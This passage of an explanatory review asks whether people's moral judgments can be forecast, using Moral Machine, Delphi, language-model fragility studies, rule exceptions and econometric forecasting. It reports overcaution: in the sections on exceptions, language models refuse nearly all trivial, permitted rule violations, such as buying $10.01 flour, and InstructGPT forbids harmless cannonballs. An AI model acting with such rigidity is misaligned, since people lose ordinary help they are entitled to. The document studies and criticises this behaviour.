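so some of the gap between the theory and the data is just noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network's forecasts instead. Each of these draws on many similar dilemmas, so one odd result has little effect on it.

The largest gaps were in dilemmas where a person was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and the car had to swerve to save the person. Suppose being a person rather than a dog adds 1 point, needing the car to swerve subtracts 0.6, and crossing illegally subtracts 1.1 (invented numbers). The person's side scores 0.7 less than the dog's, so the theory predicts that 67% of people will kill the person. In the real dilemma with the largest gap, the theory predicted that 70% would kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and 30% did. People seem to treat saving humans over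 animals as a rule that smaller considerations can't outweigh, so the researchers added that rule to the theory. They repeated the comparison three more times, adding more rules and combinations of rules.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 63.0% |
| Points for characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| Theory after four rounds of changes | 76.8% |
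| Neural network | 76.8% |

The improved theory also contained patterns that nobody had built into the experiment. Participants were less likely to protect criminals than other humans when the alternative was killing an animal. They were lenient towards children crossing illegally, but less lenient if an adult was crossing with them. When there was no crossing signal, they gave the benefit of the doubt to people they valued more, such as athletes, but not to people they valued less.

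Agrawal and colleagues tested these patterns in three new preregistered experiments. Participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans when the alternative was saving a dog, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. In the experiment on children, the researchers found three of the four differences they expected, and no difference in seven of the eight cases where they expected none. All eight predictions in the last experiment held.

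This is good evidence that the patterns are real and hold for other participants, but weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the new experiments used the same kinds of character and road. Neither the theory nor the network has an input for a character outside the list of twenty. The hospital should still check its points equation for the same flaw. If respondents believe that a patient who will die within a week must come first, no number of waiting years should outweigh that, but at 0.3 points a year the equation will rank someone who has waited long enough above that patient.

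### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model that predicts whether people will approve of almost any situation described in a few words. The researchers trained it on about 1.7 million judgments by paid online workers. Most of the situations came from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and a newspaper advice column. The workers were mainly educated white Americans, and the researchers present Delphi as predicting what such people think, not what is right.

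*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts on held-out situations matched the workers' 92.8% of the time, while agreement for general-purpose models ranged from 60.2% for GPT-3 to 79.5% for GPT-4. Some of Delphi's lead comes from having learned how the workers in this collection usually answer, since GPT-3 rose to 82.8% after seeing some examples.

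The held-out situations came from the same sources as the training data, so the researchers also wrote 259 new situations in which added context could change the verdict. Delphi judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. It was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3 on these situations. Whenever context changed people's judgments, Delphi's changed in the same direction, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5% of cases. This is encouraging, though Delphi's developers also chose the situations.

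Visitors to Delphi's public website soon found stranger answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. The training data probably contained very few gifts worth $15 million. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi also struggled with potentially unlawful actions, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

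Another weakness is that nobody knows how well the 1.7 million judgments represent the cases a forecaster will meet. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi depends on a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgment, and that it is unclear how anyone could determine what such a sample looks like. The data also include judgments that are not moral, such as that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy. The 92.8% is therefore an average over one particular mixture of easy and hard cases. If a large share of them are as easy as the soy milk case, the figure is weak evidence of how well Delphi would predict judgments about kidneys.

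Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to collect people's judgments on questions Delphi had got wrong on the website and train it on them. This cut its error rate from 1.3% to 0.7% in a test of whether it would affirm the same human rights for different groups. This remedy works only if someone can ask people about the cases that went wrong.

The other remedy was a system that breaks a situation into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts based on ten general principles, such as not killing, and looks for the combination with the fewest contradictions. It was meant for questions that Delphi could get wrong but people hardly ever would, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The principles come from moral philosophy rather than a theory of how people judge, so they may make the answers more acceptable without making them better predictions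 of human judgments.

### When one letter changes the meaning

General-purpose language models can closely match people's moral ratings without special training in moral judgment. Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation between its ratings and people's average ratings was 0.95, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together. But GPT-3.5 was trained on much of the internet, so its training data may have included similar scenarios and discussions of them.

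Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by rewriting 30 of the scenarios. They altered the meaning of each scenario by changing as few words as possible, sometimes only one letter. They then randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the rewritten scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

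Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, which had been fitted to human choices. Both people and models were told in the instructions that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that the odd wording was not a mistake.

One original scenario was "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", and the new version replaced "shame" with "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.82. In another scenario, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. People's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. The table gives the results for all 30 scenarios.

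| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. Llama and Centaur did better than the two GPT models, but fitting Centaur to human choices made almost no difference.

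The near-perfect correlations on the original wording were easy to achieve because all 30 scenarios were plainly good or plainly bad, with average human ratings either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A forecaster that gave +3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would have correlated at 0.99 with people's ratings. In the new versions, 28 of the 30 averages were between −2 and 2, so a forecaster had to make finer distinctions to get a high correlation.

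That explains some of the drop, but not the rating for shaving an elder's beard. Disagreement among people doesn't explain that rating either, since roughly 190 people rated each version and chance would move an average by only about 0.2 points. The models may have treated the unexpected word as a typing error and judged the more familiar sentence, despite the instructions. Whatever the cause, the problem would be the same for the hospital, because a patient with a "working" pig kidney and one with a "failing" pig kidney differ by one word, and the forecast for Anna depends on that word.

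All four models are old by 2026 standards. Schröder and colleagues note that language models used to confuse opposites such as "good" and "bad" and that larger models do this less often, so newer models may well do better on the rewritten scenarios. The 2026 studies described below tested some newer models, but none repeated this experiment, so they can't show whether the failure persists.

The closest test is in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other recent models ten pairs of scenarios that differed in wording but not in meaning. Every model reached the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs. But a model that ignored small changes would also pass this test, since the verdict should never change between versions. The problem with GPT-4o-mini in Schröder's experiment was that its ratings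 barely moved.

### Narrator, format and context

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests whether language models give the same verdict when a dilemma is altered but its moral conflict stays the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 judged who was at fault in original and altered versions of 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The table shows how often a verdict changed.

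| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question three times) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| A different narrative voice | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits had no more effect than asking the same question again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, changed about a quarter of the verdicts. The 55% figure is less certain than the others because a program had to sort free-form answers into categories, and two people doing the same job agreed only 66% of the time.

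Verdicts changed most often when the model had originally blamed nobody. In one such story, a man asked his anxious girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced the question at the end of the story with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him.

These figures compare each model with itself, not with people. A reader may also lose sympathy for a man who insists he did nothing wrong, and a good forecaster would then have to change its verdict too. The effect of the format is harder to defend, because asking for the explanation first or last has no bearing on what the public would think, yet it changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. A hospital that asked in only one way would not know how much its forecast for Anna depended on that choice. Asking in several ways and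 comparing the answers would take little effort.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared how added context changes the moral judgments of models and people. They started from dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added text that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims the decision-maker's own family. With these additions, the 22 models they tested mostly became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

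In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, context about family had an effect of 12.2 points, suffering 10.5 and benefits 8.3. Benefits had the largest effect on most of the models. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to context as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same kind of answer as the public on half of the original dilemmas, but its reactions to family had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older, smaller model, agreed with people on 35% of the dilemmas, but its reactions to suffering had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs.

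With only 20 dilemmas, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2 or more, so the ranking of individual models is unreliable. The general finding matters more for the hospital, which could confirm that a model matches the public on ordinary pairs of patients and still mispredict the effect of the pig kidney, because that effect is a reaction to new context.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. So far there is little sign that this makes their moral verdicts steadier or more like people's, even though it gives them more opportunity to detect unusual wording or context.

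Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude, judge dilemmas in three formats. Verdicts changed with the format 19.4% of the time, about as often as with ordinary models. The models often checked or reconsidered their conclusions while reasoning. When a model did so in all three formats, its verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never did. Checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, because the same dilemmas prompted it in different models. Those dilemmas seem to have no clear answer.

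Madur compared five models with their reasoning switched on and off, using 100 scenarios. The verdict changed in 1% to 9% of them, depending on the model. On 21 scenarios where the models disagreed, reasoning raised the average number of agreeing model pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but this gain could be due to chance. The models could also agree more with each other while moving away from the public's judgments. Sauter and Schirmer, who had human answers, found that turning reasoning on made only a marginal difference to their results.

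Reasoning might even make a model's survey forecasts worse. Respondents usually give a quick reaction, and a model that reasons for longer may produce a more defensible answer than the one most people give. None of these studies tested this directly.

### How accurate can a forecast be?

The best models of the Moral Machine predicted 76.8% of choices, close to the estimated limit of 80.4%. The limit is below 100% because people disagree about the same dilemma. If 70% of people would swerve, the best forecast for someone about whom nothing else is known is "swerve", which will be wrong 30% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the limit by forecasting each dilemma's majority answer.

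The true limit is probably lower, because this method uses the same answers to make the forecast and to check it. Suppose three people answer a dilemma on which the public is evenly divided. They will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority answer will seem to be right

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 100\% + \frac{3}{4} \times 67\% = 75\%$$

of the time, although no forecaster could do better than 50% with new people. With millions of different dilemmas, many had few participants, so the models may have been closer to the limit than the gap of 3.6 points suggests.

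The limit on accuracy depends on the questions. Delphi's 92.8% accuracy doesn't show that it predicts better than the models of Moral Machine judgments, because its data include many situations on which nearly everyone agrees.

People's moral judgments also vary from one occasion to another. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* asked participants to judge five dilemmas like the one where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Some judged them again at least eight days later, and the correlation between their average answers on the two occasions was 0.66. If the variation between sessions is random, even a forecaster who knew each person's settled tendency exactly could expect a correlation with the answers from one session of at most the square root of this, about 0.81.

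*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) examined the hospital's kind of question by giving participants the same kidney choices in several sessions. Its results matter for any tool that learns from a single survey, because the tool may fit answers that people would not repeat. If a respondent has a fixed chance *p* of choosing Anna each time the question is asked, two of their answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, that probability is 18%, and the best possible forecast of the next answer will be right 90% of the time. At *p* = 0.7, it is 42%, and the best forecast will be right only 70% of the time.

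People's changes of mind don't limit forecasts of the public as a whole in the same way. If 1,000 people answer and each has some chance of changing her mind, the changes mostly cancel out, and a good model could forecast the share choosing Anna to within a few points. The hospital can measure the noise in its own survey by asking the same respondents about the same pairs a few weeks later. If the totals stay about the same even though many individuals change their answers, the totals are a fair target for a forecaster. If the totals change too, the hospital has to decide which of the two surveys the forecast should match.

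## Can judgments about exceptions to rules be predicted?

A hospital offers each kidney to the patient who has waited longest, a rule most people would recognize. Anna has waited longest, but she lives on a working pig kidney, so the hospital has to decide whether to make an exception and pass her over. Exceptions are a hard test for any predictor because the rule is familiar but the case is new. Past answers mostly show people applying the rule, without recording what they think it is for, and that often decides the new case.

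People's judgments about exceptions to rules follow patterns that a short theory can describe. In tests so far, however, a model built on such a theory has predicted these judgments only as well as ordinary machine learning. Language models have applied rules much more strictly than people do, except when researchers fitted them to people's answers.

### A quick question at the deli

If a woman walked past eight people waiting at a deli to ask whether the soup contains nuts, most of them would probably not mind. Sydney Levine, Edmond Awad, Joshua Tenenbaum and other psychologists have proposed several ways people might reach that judgment.

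One way to judge the case is to consider the purpose of the rule. A deli line keeps service orderly and treats everyone's claim to it as equal. The woman hardly interferes with this, since she has only a quick question and isn't trying to get a sandwich before anyone else. Another way is to add up gains and losses. If she takes ten seconds, the eight customers lose 80 seconds in total, while she saves perhaps ten minutes. People might also ask what would happen if everyone with a quick question did the same, which at a deli would mean a few short interruptions. Or they might imagine what all nine people would agree to if they discussed it. Everyone in the line may have a quick question some other day, so they would probably let her go ahead.

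All of these lead to the same answer at the deli, but not at an airport information desk. Everyone in line there is waiting to have a quick question answered, and if they all felt free to go to the front, there would be no line. The woman still takes ten seconds and saves ten minutes, so a predictor that had learned from delis how people weigh delay against benefit would forecast, probably wrongly, that people will let her through.

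### A stranger's offer

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested the idea of an imagined agreement, which they call virtual bargaining. They invented a story too odd for participants to have a ready-made verdict. A rich stranger offers a man, Hank, money to damage his neighbor's property, for example by painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead. Each of 360 participants saw one offer and judged whether it would be morally acceptable for Hank to do each of ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people estimated the smallest sum for which an owner would agree to each kind.

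People's verdicts depended on both the offer and the neighbor's price, as they should if people imagine what the neighbor would agree to. Levine and colleagues fitted an equation in which the log-odds of approval rise by 0.136 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the offer and fall by 0.212 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the price. In this equation, if the price rises tenfold, the offer has to rise about 36-fold to keep the same share of people in favor.

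Someone who only wanted the largest total gain would also care about both numbers, so the researchers tested cases where the explanations differ. In one experiment, Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve. Hank had also read about Carol, whose house someone had repainted by mistake. A person who wanted the money to do the most good should have told Hank to give it to charity, but only 1.8% of the 163 participants did. Another 42.3% said he should accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, and nobody said he should give it to Carol alone. Virtual bargaining predicts this difference, because Hank needs Steve's agreement and not Carol's. In another experiment, participants more often told Hank to accept and share the money when they read that his neighbor was a reasonable person who would probably agree.

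These experiments are good evidence that imagined agreement affects some people's verdicts, but weaker evidence that the theory can predict verdicts, because the researchers fitted the equation to the same answers it describes. A stricter test would have been to fit the equation to verdicts on offers of up to $10,000, then use it unchanged to predict the verdicts at $1 million.

The theory also doesn't describe everyone. About 60% of participants in the first experiment said every kind of damage they saw was unacceptable. They may have applied the property rule strictly or imagined a neighbor who would never agree. In either case, a forecaster who assumed everyone bargains would overestimate how many people approve of an exception.

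### What if everyone felt free to do it?

An earlier study, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, examined the question "What if everyone did that?". Taken literally, it would make it wrong to be a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. The researchers propose that people instead ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Most people have no wish to be dentists, so that freedom does no harm. They write the theory as

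$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau (U(0) - U(n)) + \beta}}$$

Here *n* is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and *U*(*n*) is everyone's total welfare if all of them do it. The parameter τ sets how strongly welfare affects the verdict, and β sets how people lean when the difference in welfare is small.

Suppose a lake can support up to seven people using a new fishing hook that catches more fish. In one case, three people want the hook and each would gain one unit of welfare from using it, so *U*(3) is 3. In another, ten people want it. The fish would die out if they all used it, and *U*(10) is −10. With *U*(0) = 0, τ = 0.3 and β = 0 (invented numbers), the theory forecasts that 71% of people will accept one man's use of the hook in the first case and 5% in the second. In both cases he is the only one who will actually use it, and one hook harms nobody,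 so a theory based only on actual consequences would give the same forecast for both.

Levine and colleagues gave participants explanations of why such acts are wrong and asked which ones were convincing. For cases like the fishing hook, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, and in 20% they accepted that the act had harmed someone. People's explanations can differ from the process behind their verdicts, so the researchers also varied the number of people who wanted to act. They report that many adults, and also children, made judgments consistent with the theory.

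Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to queues in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*. Participants watched characters in a virtual world stand in line for water, and judged those who left the line to reach it sooner. For each scene, a program simulated every character heading straight for the water and measured what happened. The simulated outcomes, along with measures of actual welfare and harm, helped explain participants' judgments.

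### The theory against machine learning

Awad and colleagues compared a model built on these ideas with standard machine learning. Participants read about people who want to cut in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, in 25 scenarios that varied the delay, the benefit to the person cutting, and the benefit to those waiting. The more successful version of the model makes a forecast in three steps:

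1. It takes the location and the person's reason for cutting.
2. It uses other participants' answers to estimate how people rate the consequences, such as the delay and the benefits.
3. It forecasts whichever verdict was most common in the training data for that combination.

The abstract of the full paper, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024), says this approach captures human judgments more accurately than standard machine learning. The scores in the same authors' summary, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), support a weaker claim. The model and XGBoost, a program for the gradient boosting method behind BEAST-GB, each predicted 78.7% of verdicts correctly, while a random forest predicted 76.5%.

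The tie on familiar cases would matter little if the structured model did better on new ones, but this test could not show whether it does. The researchers used cross-validation, and if they split the answers at random, as is usual, every scenario in the test had also appeared in training. The structured model should have an advantage on a reason for cutting that was not in the data, because people can rate its delay and benefits even if they have never judged whether it justifies cutting.

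### Asking a language model step by step

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested a language model on the same ideas. Its test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 cases involving three rules, which forbid cutting in line, interfering with someone else's property, and cannonballing (jumping in with a big splash) into the pool at an imaginary summer camp. For each rule, the researchers varied whether breaking it would defeat its purpose, and who would gain or lose and by how much. The test also includes people's verdicts on every case. For example, 88% thought a diabetic who urgently needs sugar could go to the front of a deli line, but only 5% would let a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours skip the line.

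The pool rule is the most useful of the three here because the researchers invented it, so no language model could have read about exceptions to it. In some cases the camp forbids cannonballs because they splash the children's art, and in others because the noise distracts the children. One case describes a girl so small that her jump makes no loud sound, though it still makes a big splash. Her jump would do no harm if the rule were about noise, but when the rule protected the art, only 32% of people would let her jump.

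Jin and colleagues first asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, directly whether each exception was acceptable. They then led it through the steps that people are thought to follow, asking about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, before asking for a verdict that took its answers into account. The table compares the two methods with Delphi++, a version of Delphi with extra training, and with a baseline that always answers no. F1 is a score out of 100 that, unlike accuracy, penalizes a model for always giving the same answer. The last column shows the average distance between the forecasts and the share of people who said yes.

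| | F1 | Accuracy | Average error in the share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 46.0 | 60.8% | 26 points |
| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 62.2% | 34 points |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 53.9 | 64.4% | 38 points |
| InstructGPT, asked step by step | 64.5 | 66.1% | 38 points |

The steps made the model much less rigid. Refusals of exceptions that people would allow fell from nearly all of its mistakes when it was asked directly to about two-thirds with the steps. But accuracy rose by less than two points, which is within the variation between different wordings of the questions. The model's forecasts of how many people would say yes did not improve, and they were worse than the baseline's. The baseline's other scores suggest that the researchers treated it as giving roughly even odds on every case.

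The improvement also came almost entirely from the rule about lines, where F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1. On the property rule, F1 stayed at about 70, which is the score for always answering "no". On the invented pool rule, where reasoning should have mattered most, F1 rose only from 50.5 to 54.0.

This may be because the model could not carry out the most important step. Jin and colleagues scored its answers to the separate questions and found that it did better than chance on gains and losses, but worse than chance on the purpose of the rule. For example, it would forbid a cannonball even when there was no art class to disturb. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the case.

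### Limits that people bend

InstructGPT dates from 2022, so its scores are out of date. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 13 later models, including OpenAI's o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different set of exceptions. Newer models have since replaced these, but they were among the strongest of their time.

The researchers wrote ten scenarios, each with a stated limit and six sizes of violation, and put them to 303 Americans. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and to pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. At $10.01, 92.3% said they would buy it. Most also said they would deliver a pizza to a customer 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% would refuse if the customer were 15 miles outside it.

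The models refused almost every exception, whatever its size. The OpenAI models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and size, and the Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48. Prompting for better reasoning did not help much. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think like a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, it still refused to spend the extra cent, on the grounds that the friend might be upset. Having GPT-4o-mini reason in steps reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

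The researchers asked each model what it would do as a shopper or an official, not what most people would do, so these figures don't show that the models were unable to predict people. A model that won't spend $10.01 might still correctly predict that nine people in ten would. A hospital that uses a language model for forecasts should therefore ask it what the public would decide rather than what it would decide itself, and check whether the two answers differ.

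DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers, with a separate model for each scenario. Some models were trained only on yes or no answers, and others also on the reasons people gave, which were usually about a sentence long. The table shows the average difference between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points. The last row is for models trained on one scenario and tested on the other nine.

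| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Fitted to yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fitted to answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fitted to answers with reasons, new scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Only about 50 people judged each combination, so even a perfect forecaster would miss by around 5 points. The best of these models were still well short of that accuracy.

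The researchers conclude that a model needs to learn how people decide, not just what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, since the model did better with 50 reasons than with 303 plain answers, but Gemini did slightly better with plain answers. The rows in the GPT-4o comparison also cover slightly different scenarios, because OpenAI's system rejected some of the training data.

The most encouraging result is that the models also moved closer to people's judgments on scenarios they had not trained on. GPT-4o closed almost half of the gap, and Gemini closed more than half. The models might only have learned to say yes more often, so DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether they also responded to the size of the violation. They compared the models' refusal rates with people's under every possible ordering of the six sizes, and the true order gave the closest match. So the models had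 learned to treat small violations more leniently than large ones.

This is a real gain, but it doesn't require any grasp of what a rule is for. All ten scenarios have a stated policy, a sympathetic request and a violation that ranges from slight to serious, so a model could do well by learning that people forgive small violations and good excuses. It would then go wrong where a small violation defeats the purpose of the rule. For example, a kidney from a donor with type AB blood is only one letter off for a patient with type A, but her body may reject it. The transfer figures are also only for models that had learned from reasons, so they don't show whether learning from reasons caused the transfer.

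### Simulation or a better theory?

According to the theory of virtual bargaining, a participant who judges Hank simulates a negotiation between him and his neighbor. The equation that Levine and colleagues fitted calculates a forecast from an offer and a price, without simulating the negotiation. By the definitions used for gambles, it is a behavioral theory about a simulation in the participant's head. Kwon and colleagues came closer to building a simulator, because their program runs the world that participants are supposed to imagine. The program is still unlikely to match what people do, since nobody works out the path of every character in a crowd. When prompted step by step, InstructGPT wrote out something like the sequence people follow, but it got the purpose of the rules wrong.

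So far, the main benefit of human structure is that it identifies the quantities that should carry over to a new case. Virtual bargaining could make a prediction about a kind of damage that nobody has judged, as long as people can say what price an owner would want, whereas the points equation could not do the same for a pig kidney. Because that price comes from a different question than the one being forecast, using it tests the theory more fairly than using a weight estimated from the verdicts themselves.

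The hospital could test universalization in a similar way. It could tell half of its respondents that Anna is one of ten patients on the waiting list with a working pig kidney, and the other half that she is one of 20,000. The descriptions of Anna and Ben are otherwise identical in the two versions, so the points equation gives the same forecast for both. If people ask what would happen if every such patient kept her place, fewer of them should choose Anna in the second version. But the theory's clearest successes involve acts that are harmless unless many people do them, and every kidney given to a patient like Anna is one that a patient on dialysis doesn't get. People may therefore judge her case only by its actual consequences.

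## Can choices be predicted in situations that have not yet occurred?

The public's verdict on Anna in a world where pig kidneys have lasted fifteen years is a counterfactual judgment, and the hospital can't survey that world. But economists have sometimes forecast people's choices in a situation before it existed and checked the forecast once it did. Two well-known forecasts were very close overall, although the totals hid larger errors. It is harder to forecast the wishes of a patient who can no longer decide about her own treatment, because nobody can check the answer. In tests that use a substitute for that answer, relatives and simple statistics have predicted about equally well.

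### The Lucas critique

Suppose 60% of patients accept a pig kidney when a hospital offers one. The hospital then adopts a rule that anyone with a working pig kidney loses her place in line for a human one. A forecaster who still expects 60% to accept will probably be wrong, because patients who accept could now lose their place in line.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized the models that economists used to compare government policies. He argued that people's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect, so the numbers that economists fitted to decisions under the old policy will change too.

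In one of his examples, people spend according to the income they expect in the long run, which they estimate from their present and past income. An economist can fit an equation that links spending to those incomes and predict spending well for years. Now the government announces a permanent yearly payment. People who believe the announcement raise their spending at once by the full amount they will ever raise it. The equation treats the first payment like any other rise in income, which might not last. After *n* payments, it forecasts only this share of the true increase:

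$$1 - \beta\lambda^{n}$$

β is the value people put on next year's money relative to this year's, and λ is larger the more they rely on older incomes in their estimates. With invented values of 0.95 for β and 0.6 for λ, the equation forecasts 43% of the true increase in the first year and 66% in the second. This error fades over time, but Lucas showed that it may not if the payments grow every year.

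Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying machinery by assuming that firms regard any credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy its machines now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically unavailable for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method gives, though he thought a more realistic model would reduce the figure somewhat.

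Lucas's most important example was inflation. Economists' models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his account, sellers produce more when their prices rise because they can't tell at first whether other prices have risen too. If all prices rise by 5% every year, sellers come to expect it and produce no more than before.

Lucas accepted that the models he criticized made good short-term forecasts, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies, for much the same reason that a held-out test is weak evidence about a new kind of case. He also doubted that any model could forecast the response to a policy the government improvises, since no forecaster can know what people will expect from it. The hospital should therefore announce its rule about pig kidneys before trying to forecast how patients will respond.

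### Forecasting the passengers of an unbuilt railway

A structural model is meant to remain valid when policy changes. It estimates people's preferences separately from their constraints, such as prices, incomes and the options available. To forecast a policy's effect, the modeler changes the constraints, holds preferences fixed, and calculates what people would choose. For pig kidneys, the model might estimate how much patients value a year without dialysis and their chance of a human kidney, then recalculate their choices under the new rule. This assumes that preferences stay the same, an instance of the parameter invariance that generalization tests rely on.

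In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden tried this approach on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two areas from their size and the travel time between them. These models were of little use for a kind of transport that didn't exist yet. McFadden instead modeled how individuals choose between ways of traveling, using each option's attributes, such as cost and travel time.

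A simplified version shows how such a model can cover a new option. Suppose a commuter's past choices show that each minute of travel subtracts 0.03 points and each dollar subtracts 0.4. A car trip takes 20 minutes and costs $1, so it scores −1.0. A bus trip takes 60 minutes and costs $0.50, so it scores −2.0. A train trip will take 50 minutes, including the walk, and cost $1.50, so it scores −2.1. With more than two options, the formula that the hospital uses for Anna and Ben becomes

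$$P(\text{train}) = \frac{e^{-2.1}}{e^{-1.0} + e^{-2.0} + e^{-2.1}} \approx 20\%$$

A choice model can forecast how many people will ride a train that no one has yet taken, because it represents the train as a new combination of travel time and cost.

McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975. He gave the results in ACCESS Magazine (2002).

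| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Error in the forecast | Actual share in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 0.1 points too high | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 2.7 points too high | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 1.2 points too high | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 4.1 points too low | 59.9% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. It was loosely based on a gravity model, with what McFadden called a dollop of boosterism. According to another writer in ACCESS Magazine, BART had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 but got 131,400.

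The 6.3% forecast was accurate partly by luck. McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because it overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. The team also overestimated bus use. The formula may have contributed to the bus error, since it assumes that a new option takes the same fraction of users from every old one. In the example, the train takes about a fifth of the drivers and a fifth of the bus passengers. If bus passengers are more willing to switch than drivers, the formula overestimates how many of them keep taking the bus.

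Few later forecasts for railways in other cities came close to the actual numbers. The planners could have used McFadden's methods but may not have, so these errors aren't clear evidence against structural models. Still, the best-known success is one forecast in one city.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997, Mexico began to pay poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The program, PROGRESA, included a randomized experiment in 506 villages. At first, only poor families in 320 of them could receive the payments. The average transfer was about $55 a month, or a quarter of a family's income.

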